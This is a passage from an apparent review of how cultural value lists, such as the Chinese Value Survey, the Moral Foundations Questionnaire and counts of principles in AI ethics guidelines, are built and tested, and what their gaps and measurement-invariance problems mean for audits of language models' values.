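Bond later helped revise the dimension. In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, Minkov, Bond and colleagues (2018) conclude that its structure lacks theoretical coherence. Using new data from 54 countries, they propose a statistically similar dimension that contrasts flexibility with "monumentalism", Minkov's earlier term for societies where people tend to see themselves as proud and unchanging, like a monument. The revised version replicated well in the later test of Hofstede's model. The difference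 between countries therefore looks real, but the eight values that first revealed it probably don't describe it best.

The factors also change when researchers study individuals. Matthews (2000), in *The Chinese Value Survey*, analysed answers from 151 ethnically Chinese students at universities in South Australia. Persistence and personal steadiness, which are at opposite ends of Bond's factor, both loaded positively on one factor (0.73 and 0.61). The fifth dimension is therefore a poor guide to how one person's values fit together, though this doesn't refute the country-level result, as the example of thrift and tradition shows.

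In a larger study of individuals, Montag, Ko and Sindermann (2022) gave the survey to 813 people in German, 404 in English and 331 in Chinese in Taiwan. Their best version kept 29 of the 40 items, grouped into two factors, and still did not fit the data well.

It is unclear what a chatbot's score on long-term orientation would mean to an AI auditor, because the dimension summarizes differences between national averages rather than between individual respondents. Even if the auditor treats the chatbot as a person, the studies of individuals give little reason to expect the eight items to correlate.

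The list is also incomplete for China. In *A classification of Chinese culture*, Fan (2000) used the 40 values as the basis for a list of 71. Asking Chinese scholars removes one source of coverage error, but scholars are a narrow group, and each can name only the values that come to mind.

### What people call immoral

A list can also miss something because a word covers different things in different languages. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues asked roughly 600 students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" The students gave 1,259 usable examples, which the researchers sorted into 46 categories.

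Killing was among the ten most common categories in both Canada and Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. The reverse was true of spitting in the street. In two further studies, other students judged whether particular acts were immoral, wrong but not immoral, or not wrong at all, and rated how harmful and how uncivilized they were. Buchtel and colleagues conclude that Chinese people use "immoral" mainly for uncivilized behaviour, while Westerners link it more closely to harm.

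Chinese students consider killing unacceptable. Buchtel (2023) explains in *Moral disciplining provides a satisfying explanation for Chinese lay concepts of immorality* that they tend to call violent and harmful acts criminal and reserve "immoral" for acts that show a coarse character.

The translation could explain part of the difference. Buchtel and colleagues used *bu daode* for "immoral" and checked the choice with 47 bilingual students. Of the 16 students asked for a translation, 15 wrote that phrase, and the other 31 all preferred it to a word meaning "evil". The Hong Kong results also suggest that translation doesn't explain all of the difference. Students there answered the same Chinese question as those in Beijing and Shanghai, yet the pattern of their examples correlated significantly with the Western ones.

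Even a translation that bilinguals accept can therefore change what ends up on a list. A reviewer who searched English texts for "immoral" and Chinese texts for *bu daode* would find many examples of violence in the English texts and many examples of bad manners in the Chinese ones. Searching in more languages would widen the sampling frame, but the reviewer would also have to check what the search phrase refers to in each language.

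### A Chinese moral dictionary

Researchers often measure morality in large collections of text by using a program to count words from a moral dictionary, which sorts words by the moral concern they express. The best-known English dictionaries use moral foundations theory, which began with five basic concerns, including care and loyalty. Cheng and Hale note in *Beyond English* that most tools for this work were developed primarily for English.

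*C-MFD 2.0* (2023) describes a Chinese version of the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Its developers began with an existing translation of the English dictionaries, then searched a large general Chinese dictionary for moral words the translation lacked. Four experts sorted the words in four rounds, and 202 crowdworkers checked the results. The developers kept the five moral foundations and proposed several more candidates for the Chinese context.

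This is close to the dictionary check suggested earlier for Schwartz's list, and it turned up words that the experts could not comfortably place in the existing categories. But the experts started with the five foundations in mind, so they may have assigned some Chinese concerns to them too readily. The new candidates are also based on the experts' sorting, not on factors in speakers' ratings.

### Chinese lists in AI audits

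Several recent AI projects use Chinese value lists, but not lists made the way Bond's was. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025), a study of the mechanisms inside language models that produce value-related behaviour, uses 12 "Chinese Social Values" in three groups:

- National level: prosperity, democracy, justice and rule of law.
- Society level: civility, harmony, freedom and equality.
- Personal level: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendliness.

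These are the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese government promotes, although the official version puts civility and harmony at the national level, and justice and rule of law at the level of society. The Chinese Value Survey also includes harmony and patriotism, along with filial piety, thrift, face and a sense of shame, which are not among the 12. The government's list is a reasonable choice for auditing whether a model follows official doctrine, but a poor one for finding out which values Chinese families teach their children.

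The study presents models with realistic dilemmas in Chinese and English and records what they choose to do, so it doesn't rely on their descriptions of their own values. However, although the value names came from China, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, an American model from OpenAI, to generate the dilemmas that test values such as dedication and integrity. If its dilemmas tend to reflect American offices and families, the test may be less Chinese than the list of values. Chinese readers could check this by judging whether each dilemma is realistic and whether it involves the value it is supposed to test.

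*C-VARC* (2025), a collection of Chinese value rules for aligning language models, also has national, societal and personal levels. *ABench* (2026) tests models on 16 core value dimensions and uses keywords to pick out items specific to China. Most of the keywords concern law, territory and political programmes, such as "Common Prosperity" and "One Country Two Systems". They also include "Traditional Virtues", but a question about whether a son should move home to care for his mother might contain none of the keywords. A keyword count would then understate how much of the test concerns Chinese family life.

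The choice of list could also affect claims about what Chinese models value. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) concludes that language models from China tend to reinforce American values, despite a government directive to align them with socialist values. The paper recommends checking this with different surveys. Bond's results suggest including at least one survey whose items came from Chinese sources, because a model could resemble Americans on a Western survey and still differ from them on thrift, face or filial piety.

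## The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Moral foundations theory, the basis of the moral dictionaries in the previous section, holds that people everywhere judge right and wrong by the same few innate concerns, which each culture develops in its own way. Psychologists measure these concerns with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and AI researchers have begun giving it to language models. Its makers tested the first version on mostly American volunteers, and it worked badly for other groups. A 2023 version works better, but comparing countries' averages is still risky, and several AI audits rely on such comparisons.

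### Where the foundations came from

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed the theory in 2004. As Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, recount, they reviewed evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology, and picked the five concerns for which the evidence seemed strongest:

- Care: sparing others physical and emotional harm.
- Fairness: treating people justly and not cheating.
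- Loyalty: standing by one's own group, if necessary against outsiders.
- Authority: deferring to legitimate leaders and defending traditions.
- Purity: avoiding whatever contaminates the body or the spirit.

The list was broader than some earlier ones. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, for example, had reduced morality to justice. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues reported that Brahmins in India considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. This judgment is hard to explain by justice alone, because the son violates rules of purity connected with death but doesn't harm or cheat anyone.

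In 2013, the developers of moral foundations theory set out five criteria for a foundation. People must commonly raise the concern when they judge others, react to it quickly and emotionally, and hold it in many cultures. There must also be evidence that the concern is innate, and an evolutionary explanation for it. Like Schwartz's search for universal values, the requirement that a concern be widespread rules out any that matter in only one region. The developers did not regard the list as finished, and wrote that there might be 74 foundations, or 122, or only five.

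### A questionnaire tested on volunteers

Jesse Graham, Haidt and others published the questionnaire in 2011. It has 30 items, six per foundation. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgments, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they rate how much they agree with a statement, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if no one is harmed.

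Much of the data came from YourMorals.org, a website where people answer questionnaires out of curiosity and receive feedback on their morals. Of the participants, 94.7% came from Western industrialized democracies. In the key study, 80% were from the United States and 87% were white. All of them answered in English, and on average they had at least finished college.

Graham and colleagues found that five factors fitted the answers better than one or two. Researchers in several other countries confirmed this, but Atari and colleagues note that the five-factor model fell well short of the usual standards of fit in all of these follow-up studies.

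### Students in 27 countries

A study by Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, psychologists at the University of Oregon, helped persuade Atari and colleagues to build a new questionnaire. The study, published in print in 2020, used a 2012 online survey in which about 8,000 people, recruited through universities and colleges in 27 countries, answered a 20-item version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire.

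Iurino and Saucier divided the countries into three sets of nine, each covering nearly every major region of the world. This let them adjust the model on one set and check the adjustment on countries outside that set.

They first fitted the original five-factor model separately in each country of the first set. It failed in all nine, each time with an estimated correlation above 1 between at least two factors, which is impossible. Such estimates suggest that the answers support fewer distinct factors than the model contains.

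Next, they removed differences between the countries' averages, pooled the answers from the first set, and looked for five factors as close as possible to the original ones. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on the intended factor. Just one of the new factors drew substantially on both question formats, so some of the factors may partly reflect how the questions are phrased.

Iurino and Saucier then tried a revised model on the second set, allowing some items to load on several factors. The model ran in six of the nine countries: China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine. They tested measurement invariance across these six, which had 1,906 respondents in total.

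| What must be the same in all six countries | Comparative fit index | Fall from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (configural) | 0.870 | |
| Structure and loadings (metric) | 0.819 | 0.051 |
| Structure, loadings and intercepts (scalar) | 0.621 | 0.198 |

The index should ideally exceed 0.95, so the model already fitted poorly before the researchers required equal loadings. The falls in the index are also far larger than the 0.01 that researchers commonly allow. These figures overstate the model's fit because they leave out the three countries where it did not run.

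In the third set, the revised model ran only in Brazil and Singapore. A slightly simpler version also ran in Ethiopia, bringing the total to three of the nine countries.

The original model also failed in the American and German samples, and the revised one failed in Canada and England, so the problem isn't limited to using a Western questionnaire outside the West. Culture alone can't explain why a model that had fit data from American volunteers did not fit data from American students.

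Iurino and Saucier suggest several other explanations. Their respondents were paid, while the earlier volunteers had sought out the website because it interested them. The short questionnaire had only two items per foundation in each format, too few to separate the effect of the format from that of the foundation. All respondents saw the items in the same order, which can make answers to neighbouring items more alike. The national samples were small, at 139 to 411 people each. A longer questionnaire with larger samples might therefore have done better.

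### A survey that travelled better

Poor data cannot be the whole explanation, because other questionnaires did better with the same respondents. One was the Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works. Its model produced impossible estimates in only two countries. The survey had been developed from the start by an international team that included Michael Bond, who had led the work on the Chinese Value Survey. Iurino and Saucier think this international origin is probably why the model was easier to fit, and they recommend that psychologists develop their models through international collaboration where possible.

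The comparison is only suggestive, because the two questionnaires differ in subject as well as origin. Beliefs about the world may be easier to measure consistently than moral concerns. To separate the two explanations, an international team and a Western one would have to write questionnaires for the same theory and test both on the same people.

### Agreement behind the disagreement

Burak Dogruyol and colleagues (2019) reached a more favourable conclusion using the short questionnaire in 30 societies. They found that the five-factor structure held in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies, although the loadings differed between the two groups.

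Atari and colleagues criticize this study for dividing the world into two groups. Pooling many countries gives large samples, which make a model easier to estimate, but it can also hide differences within each group. For example, if loyalty items had loadings of 0.8 in Turkey and 0.4 in Japan, a combined group might show a respectable loading of 0.6 that was accurate for neither country.

The two studies disagree about whether the five factors exist in most countries. But they agree that, with unequal loadings, the questionnaire doesn't support comparisons of averages, and this affects auditors more.

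The problem also arises within the United States. Davis and colleagues (2016) found that the five-factor model fitted poorly in a sample with a larger proportion of Black participants than earlier studies had. When they tested each foundation separately on Black and white college students, the loadings matched but the intercepts did not, so the two groups' averages aren't comparable. An "American average" mixes such groups, and its value depends on how many people researchers recruited from each.

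A comparison of Iran and the United States by Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani (2020) failed at all three steps. The researchers also struggled to translate some items, including one about calling acts wrong because they are "unnatural".

### The rebuilt questionnaire

Mohammad Atari told Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Decoding morality across cultures*, that the main goal of the new questionnaire was to go beyond WEIRD populations. Atari and his colleagues wrote entirely new items and tested them on 25 populations, but they still began by reviewing the published literature on moral foundations theory and its critics. Atari then drafted 20 to 25 items for each foundation, his co-authors added more, and they settled on 116 over seven meetings.

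| Stage | Participants | Countries | Items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review and drafting | none | none | 116 |
| First test | 840 | India, United States | 90 |
| Second test | 971 | India, United States, Iran | 71 |
| Third test | 1,549 | United States, Ecuador, China | 50 |
| Main study | 3,902 | 19 others | 36 |

The pool had lost 45 items before anyone in Ecuador or China saw it. The authors had varied cultural backgrounds and took care to avoid a European slant, but all of them worked for American institutions. In the first test, participants could point out items they found unclear. This helps with wording, but it is very different from asking people in each country which moral concerns the researchers have missed, as Bond did with Chinese scholars.

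The samples were still much broader than those from YourMorals.org. In the main study, a survey company recruited about 205 people in each country, balancing them by age, gender and political views. It recruited online, which excluded people without internet access. Everyone in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa answered in English. The published table lists Spanish as the language for Morocco, where far more people speak Arabic. Unless that is a misprint, the Moroccan sample must have been very unusual.

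### Two kinds of fairness

The main change to the theory split fairness into equality and proportionality. Equality concerns equal treatment and equal outcomes, while proportionality concerns rewards that match what people contribute. A worker who does twice as much as a colleague should get the same pay under equality but more under proportionality.

The split was partly a response to critics who argued that the theory neglected equality and that proportionality was a separate concern. The new data support them. The average correlation between equality and proportionality scores was only 0.21 across the 19 countries, ranging from -0.04 in Belgium, where concern for equality was almost unrelated to concern for merit, to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

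In a later, mostly American sample, the old fairness score correlated at 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality. An auditor who used the old questionnaire and reported that a chatbot valued fairness could not have said which kind. The difference matters politically because people on the left tended to score higher on equality and people on the right on proportionality.

The name "equality" is still broader than its six items, which are all about sharing out money, resources or rewards. None covers equal rights or equal treatment by the law. The average in New Zealand was 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, which indicates limited support for equal incomes. It would be wrong to report it as indifference to equality in general.

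Filial piety again has no category of its own. The questionnaire has an item on obedience to parents and another on learning from elders, both under authority. A Brahmin son's duties after his father's death would fit better under purity, but the purity items mostly concern sex, the body and bad language.

### How well the new averages compare

Atari and colleagues fitted the six-factor model to all 19 countries in their study together and obtained a comparative fit index of 0.896. They regard this as a good fit, although it is below the ideal of 0.95 and only slightly above the 0.870 of Iurino and Saucier's revised model. The more important improvement is in coverage, since the 0.870 applies only to the six countries where the revised model ran.

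They then tested loadings and intercepts with a method called alignment, which looks for a solution in which most are nearly equal across countries and a few differ a lot. By a common rule of thumb, a scale is acceptable if no more than 25% of its loadings and intercepts differ. Like the Bayesian test of universalism, this is a looser standard than the traditional one, which requires exact equality.

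Each foundation has six items, so there are 6 × 19 = 114 intercepts to compare. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Foundation | Intercepts that differ | Share of 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.3% |
| Proportionality | 13 | 11.4% |
| Authority | 19 | 16.7% |
| Equality | 25 | 21.9% |
| Loyalty | 28 | 24.6% |
| Purity | 45 | 39.5% |

Nearly all the loadings matched, so the questionnaire seems suitable for studying how the foundations relate to other things. Comparisons of averages are less reliable. Loyalty passed, but one more differing intercept would have taken it to 25.4% and made it fail. Purity did fail, and Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing its averages. They trace the problem mostly to Argentina and Chile, but those countries account for only 10 of the 45 differing intercepts. The least consistent item compares the human body to a temple.

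Like the traditional test, alignment cannot detect a habit that shifts the answers to all of a scale's items equally. This matters here because agreement raises the score on every one of the 36 items. People who readily say that a statement describes them will therefore score high on all six foundations. Egyptians did score higher than New Zealanders on all six:

| Foundation | Egypt | New Zealand | Difference | Difference after subtracting each country's own average |
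|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.38 | 3.84 | 0.54 | -0.42 |
| Equality | 3.56 | 2.61 | 0.95 | -0.01 |
| Proportionality | 4.37 | 3.61 | 0.76 | -0.20 |
| Loyalty | 4.42 | 3.22 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| Authority | 4.18 | 3.48 | 0.70 | -0.26 |
| Purity | 4.19 | 2.58 | 1.61 | 0.65 |

The last column applies Schwartz's correction to the national averages. Egypt now leads only on loyalty and purity, and New Zealand leads on care. The corrected figures are better if Egyptians simply agree more readily, but if they care more about morality in general, the correction wrongly removes that difference. The questionnaire alone can't show which is true.

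### Ghana and the question of ancestors

*Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalysed answers to the new questionnaire from 1,049 trainee teachers at a university in Ghana, which was not among the 25 populations. The six foundations fit the data well as separate factors. The data only weakly supported the theory's further grouping of the foundations into those that protect individuals, such as care and equality, and those that bind a group together, such as loyalty and authority.

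Atari and colleagues had found a similar pattern elsewhere, with all six foundations forming a single cluster in 16 of their 19 countries. An auditor who combines a model's scores into "individualizing" and "binding" totals is therefore using a division that fits American data better than data from most other countries.

The Ghanaian result is encouraging because it comes from a new country and a paper survey, but the respondents were trainee teachers, who are better educated than most Ghanaians. A study of one country also can't show whether that country's averages are comparable with those of other countries.

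The paper also describes the ethics of the Akan, Ghana's largest ethnic group, and draws clear parallels with the theory. Respect for elders and chiefs, for example, resembles the authority foundation. But Akan ethics also includes obligations to ancestors, which none of the 36 items mentions. The questionnaire would miss this concern even if its six factors fit responses from Ghana perfectly.

According to the same paper, a study by other researchers of American and British respondents supported the new foundations but split loyalty into two factors, one for groups and one for the nation. Someone can be devoted to their friends but care little for their country, which a single loyalty score would hide.

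### Asking models for their own answers

Some auditors have language models fill in the questionnaire as if they were people. *AI Psychometrics* compared several models with politically moderate Americans and found that the models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity. The paper notes that conservatives usually stress these concerns.

The result depends heavily on the comparison group. On the new questionnaire, the average purity score is 2.58 in New Zealand and 4.19 in Egypt. A model that scored 3.4 would appear more concerned with purity than New Zealanders but less concerned than Egyptians. It is therefore fair to describe the finding in *AI Psychometrics* as "more than moderate Americans", but not as "more than people in general".

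*Made-in China, Thinking in America*, discussed in the previous section, also used the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and compared AI models' answers with those of both Chinese and American people. This is a better design, but the invariance tests give little support for comparing these two populations. The original five-factor model failed in Iurino and Saucier's American sample, and Atari and colleagues tested the new questionnaire in 19 countries that did not include China or the United States. If Chinese and American respondents use the answer scale differently, an AI model that has picked up American answering habits will look closer to Americans even on concerns that both populations share.

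A questionnaire also records only a model's answers about general principles. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) describes an alternative, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, in which respondents rate how wrong particular acts are. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues gave both instruments to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 to test whether the models were "moral hypocrites", whose judgments of cases contradict their stated values. They also tried Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 2 but got no valid results from either. An audit of this kind can therefore miss models as well as values, and the models it misses may differ from the rest.

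### Predicting the answers of 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2026), Aliah Zewail and three colleagues, including Graham and Atari, instead asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer. This tests what a model predicts about people, which may differ from the values the model itself expresses.

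The human data came from 90,802 people who rated statements on the six foundations online. The researchers adjusted these answers to match each country's population by age and sex, according to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026). They then put the same questions to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times each and collected 103,680 replies. They ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the size of the errors may have changed.

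The models overestimated the moral concern of people in some Western countries, such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones, such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The models also tended to overestimate concern for care and underestimate concern for purity. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, identify the Middle East as the region the models stereotype most.

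The researchers summarized a model's error for each country as a Euclidean distance:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Each d is the gap between the model's estimate and the human average for one foundation. If one model is right about five foundations but puts purity 0.5 points too low, the distance is 0.5. If another puts all six foundations 0.2 points too low, the distance is √(6 × 0.04), or about 0.49. The overall errors are almost the same, even though the first model is wrong about one moral concern and the second may only have failed to predict that people in that country tend to agree with statements.

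### Does the comparison need invariance?

Whether invariance matters depends on the conclusion being drawn. If the average answer in Nigeria is 4.2 and the model predicts 3.6, the prediction is wrong whatever the reason for the high answers. So the practical advice that follows from the study, that social scientists should not replace survey participants with language models, doesn't require invariance, because a useful substitute would have to reproduce people's answering habits as well as their values.

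Zewail goes further in the University of Massachusetts Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* and says that the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". This claim treats the survey averages as measures of each country's actual moral concern, which requires scalar invariance. The published alignment test covers 19 countries, and purity, one of the foundations that the models underestimated most consistently, failed it. Adjusting for age and sex doesn't help, because it reweights people's answers without changing what the answers mean.

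The pattern also has a simpler explanation than a low opinion of non-Western people. In the data from Atari and colleagues, countries culturally further from the United States tended to score higher on all six foundations. A model that gave roughly the same answers for every country would then overestimate the scores of Western populations and underestimate those of the others. If it predicted an average of 3.7 everywhere, for instance, it would be about 0.5 too high for New Zealand and 0.5 too low for Egypt.

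Japan would be a good test of this explanation because it is non-Western and has the lowest overall average of the 19 countries, at 2.73. A model that merely flattens differences between countries should overestimate Japan's average by more than it overestimates New Zealand's, whereas one that generally underrates non-Western morality should underestimate Japan's.

Neither flattening nor a general tendency to agree can easily explain all the errors. A uniform shift would move all six foundations in the same direction, but the models' estimates were too high for care and too low for purity. The finding that the models misjudge the relative importance of different concerns is therefore stronger than the finding about overall moral concern, although the failed invariance test for purity somewhat weakens the finding about relative importance.

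### Repeating the test with another theory

Zewail and colleagues tested whether asking in English had caused the errors. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in the same languages. As Dolan reports, the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations, so English was evidently not the main cause.

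They also repeated the comparison with a theory called Morality-as-Cooperation, which treats morality as seven strategies for living together, including family values, reciprocity and bravery. This time the human answers came from 63 countries and 29 languages. The pattern was the same, with large errors for non-Western populations.

This makes it unlikely that the result depends on the six foundations or on the wording of their items. It is also one of the few cases in which AI researchers have changed the value list and checked whether their conclusion held. But the second test shares some weaknesses with the first. If people in some countries agree more readily with any moral statement, they will do so on both questionnaires. A model that gives similar answers for every country will also produce the same pattern with either list. A second list can protect an audit against gaps in the first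 only if it does not have the same gaps.

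## Lists of principles counted from AI ethics guidelines

Governments, companies and campaign groups have published hundreds of guidelines on how people should build and use AI. Most set out a few principles, such as transparency or fairness. Researchers have collected the guidelines, counted how many mention each principle, and treated the most common principles as signs of global agreement. But most of the guidelines come from Europe and North America, and an organization that publishes three of them counts three times.

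### How 84 documents became 11 principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) made what was for years the largest count of principles in AI ethics guidelines. Scholarly databases don't usually index these guidelines, so the three researchers searched the web in several steps.

| Where they looked | New documents |
|---|---|
| Four web pages that collect links to guidelines | 27 |
| First 30 results of six Google searches | 10 |
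| Articles among those results that mention guidelines | 3 |
| Google results 31 to 200 | 15 |
| References in the documents already found | 17 |
| Monitoring of new publications until 23 April 2019 | 12 |
| Total | 84 |

All six Google searches used English phrases, such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI". Jobin and colleagues accepted documents in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, but a Greek guideline with no English version was unlikely to turn up in these searches and would have had to be found through one of the link pages or a citation in another guideline. Jobin and colleagues acknowledge that their collection may over-represent English documents.

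A document also had to come from an institution, refer to AI in its title or description, and take a moral position on what people should do. One researcher then tagged the relevant passages with 3,457 codes, of which 1,180 concerned ethical principles. Guided by the literature on ethics, two researchers grouped these into 13 categories, then merged two into others. The last column of the table gives the number of terms they listed under each of the remaining 11.

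| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share | Terms included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% | 8 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% | 16 |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | 71% | 9 |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% | 4 |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% | 2 |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | 49% | 6 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% | 7 |
| Trust | 28 | 33% | 1 |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% | 4 |
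| Dignity | 13 | 15% | 1 |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% | 3 |

The three categories with the most terms are among the four most common, so their breadth probably raised their counts. A document counts towards justice if it mentions diversity, accessibility or the right to challenge a decision, but it counts towards dignity only if it mentions dignity. However, privacy has only two terms and still appears in more than half of the documents, so breadth doesn't fully explain the ranking.

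Jobin and colleagues see a global convergence emerging around the first five principles, but none of the five appears in all 84 documents. Eleven documents lack transparency, 16 lack justice, 24 lack non-maleficence, 24 lack responsibility and 37 lack privacy. These 112 omissions are enough for every document to lack at least one of the five. Many documents probably contain all five, but we can't tell from the totals how many.

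Documents that use the same word may also disagree about what it means. Some hold developers responsible for what an AI system does, while others name institutions or the whole industry. Most of those that discuss trust want people to trust AI more, but one warns against trusting it too much. Jobin and colleagues report these differences and describe the convergence as only apparent.

### What counting documents rewards

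Of the 84 documents, 65 come from a particular country or from European institutions: 35 from Europe, 21 from the United States and Canada, eight from Asia and one from Australia. China and the countries of Africa and South America have no documents of their own on the list. RealKM's *Global convergence emerges around five ethical principles for AI* notes that the Beijing AI Principles came out too late to be included.

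Some organizations also count more than once. Nine of the 20 American documents come from four organizations: three from the AI Now Institute, and two each from IBM, Intel and Microsoft. Two versions of the same text by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers count as two documents. If a company publishes a second guideline that repeats its first, the apparent agreement grows even though no additional organization has endorsed the principles.

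By contrast, a text that many parties agree on counts only once. The 2018 joint statement on AI by the G7 leaders counts the same as a blog post by the software company Unity Technologies. The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence also count once. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that experts and civil society groups from 20 countries and territories outside the West, including Ghana, Kenya and Brazil, attended the conference where supporters endorsed them. It also reports that Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) without being members. A count by country of publication therefore understates how far some poorer countries have committed themselves to AI principles.

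The guidelines also aren't independent of each other. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics* examined which guidelines Chinese academics cite. Of 110 papers that cited any, 40 cited the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, 28 cited guidelines from the Chinese government, and 37 cited Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. If people who write guidelines draw on similar sources, some of the agreement between their documents comes from borrowing.

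### A search for 200 documents

*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) more than doubled the number of documents. The team, most of whom worked in Porto Alegre, Brazil, could read English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. They started from two existing collections and added documents from their own web searches.

| Origin | Jobin and colleagues | Corrêa and colleagues |
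|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 (23.8%) | 58 (29.0%) |
| United Kingdom | 14 (16.7%) | 24 (12.0%) |
| Both together | 34 (40.5%) | 82 (41.0%) |
| Japan | 4 (4.8%) | 8 (4.0%) |
| China | 0 | 11 (5.5%) |
| India | 1 (1.2%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Latin America | 0 | 7 (3.5%) |
| Africa | 0 | 1 (0.5%) |
| All documents | 84 | 200 |

The wider search brought in China and Latin America, but the combined share of the United States and the United Kingdom barely moved. One reason is that the team inherited the gaps in the collections it started from. The larger collection, AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory*, has 167 guidelines, and Corrêa and colleagues note in a preprint of their review that none are from Latin America. A 2020 report for the Council of Europe, covering 116 documents, likewise found the global south underrepresented and agreement growing around the same five principles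 as in 2019.

The ranking changed little. Transparency, justice, privacy and accountability are again in the top five, along with a category for reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness, which appears in 78% of the documents. Jobin and colleagues had counted safety and security under non-maleficence, so at least part of the change comes from sorting the same words differently.

The similar results are also weaker confirmation than they seem, because the two reviews share documents, including guidelines from IBM, the Finnish company Tieto and the British company Sage. They also share categories, because Corrêa and colleagues started with a list of principles taken from earlier reviews. They merged some and added others, such as labour rights and truthfulness, to reach 17. Solidarity was on the starting list but has no category in the final one.

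One rule for creating a category was that its principle should appear more than ten times. Latin America and Africa supplied eight documents between them, so a principle that appeared in all eight and nowhere else could not have met this rule.

The ranking varies by region and type of publisher. In Asia, 74% of documents mention doing good or avoiding harm, compared with 70% that mention accountability. Governments most often mention transparency, companies reliability, and civil society groups fairness. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, a review of 112 documents from 25 countries, also found meaningful differences between the three sectors. Reliability would therefore tend to rank higher in a sample with more company documents, whatever countries the companies came from.

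A ranking of principles also depends on when the documents were published. Corrêa and colleagues found that transparency was not among the ten most common principles in documents from 2014 but was the most common in those from 2018. Since 30.5% of their documents date from 2018, their overall ranking partly reflects people's concerns that year.

### Giving each region the same weight

*Ethics Without Teeth* (2026) compares a similar number of official declarations from each of four continents. The national declarations were chosen for their prominence in earlier reviews, including the two above, so the sample balances the regions but doesn't come from a much wider search than those reviews. The paper reports 45 national declarations, but its appendix lists only 33 declarations, regional ones included, with the principles in each. These 33 can be used to measure how much the mix of regions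 affects a ranking of principles.

Counting every document equally weights each region by the number of documents it produced. Among the documents that Jobin and colleagues found from three regions, 55% came from Europe, 33% from the United States and Canada, and 12.5% from Asia. The table first applies those weights to the 33 newer documents, with zero weight for Latin America and Africa, and then gives all five regions 20% each. The regional columns show how many entries in the appendix include each principle.

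| Principle | Europe (8) | US and Canada (4) | Asia (8) | Latin America (5) | Africa (8) | Weighted by output in 2019 | Regions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 | 72% | 66% |
| Privacy or data protection | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 63% | 56% |
| Accountability | 5 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 60% | 52% |
| Fairness or non-discrimination | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 53% | 48% |
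| Fair competition | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 29% | 13% |
| Inclusion | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 36% |
| Human rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0% | 20% |

The four most common principles keep their order, but fair competition falls from fifth place to last, overtaken by both inclusion and human rights. Jobin and colleagues counted inclusion under justice, so a rise in inclusion could have gone unnoticed in their categories. Reweighting their sample would not have revealed it either, because it contained no African or South American documents.

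The exact percentages are sensitive to small changes in the sample. One more American or Canadian document with a given principle would add five points to the last column. The counts also depend on the wording of short entries. Indonesia's entry, for instance, refers to the OECD's principles without listing them, so it counts towards none of the seven. Europe's zero for human rights probably reflects how the appendix summarizes the documents more than it reflects European priorities.

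### Do AI evaluations use these lists?

Auditors of language models may take their categories from these counts, but the evidence is weak. The audits in earlier sections mostly drew on other sources. The values that Obi and colleagues gave as examples relevant to AI all fit into the 11 principles, but such words are so common in AI ethics that the resemblance is not strong evidence that the values came from the counts.

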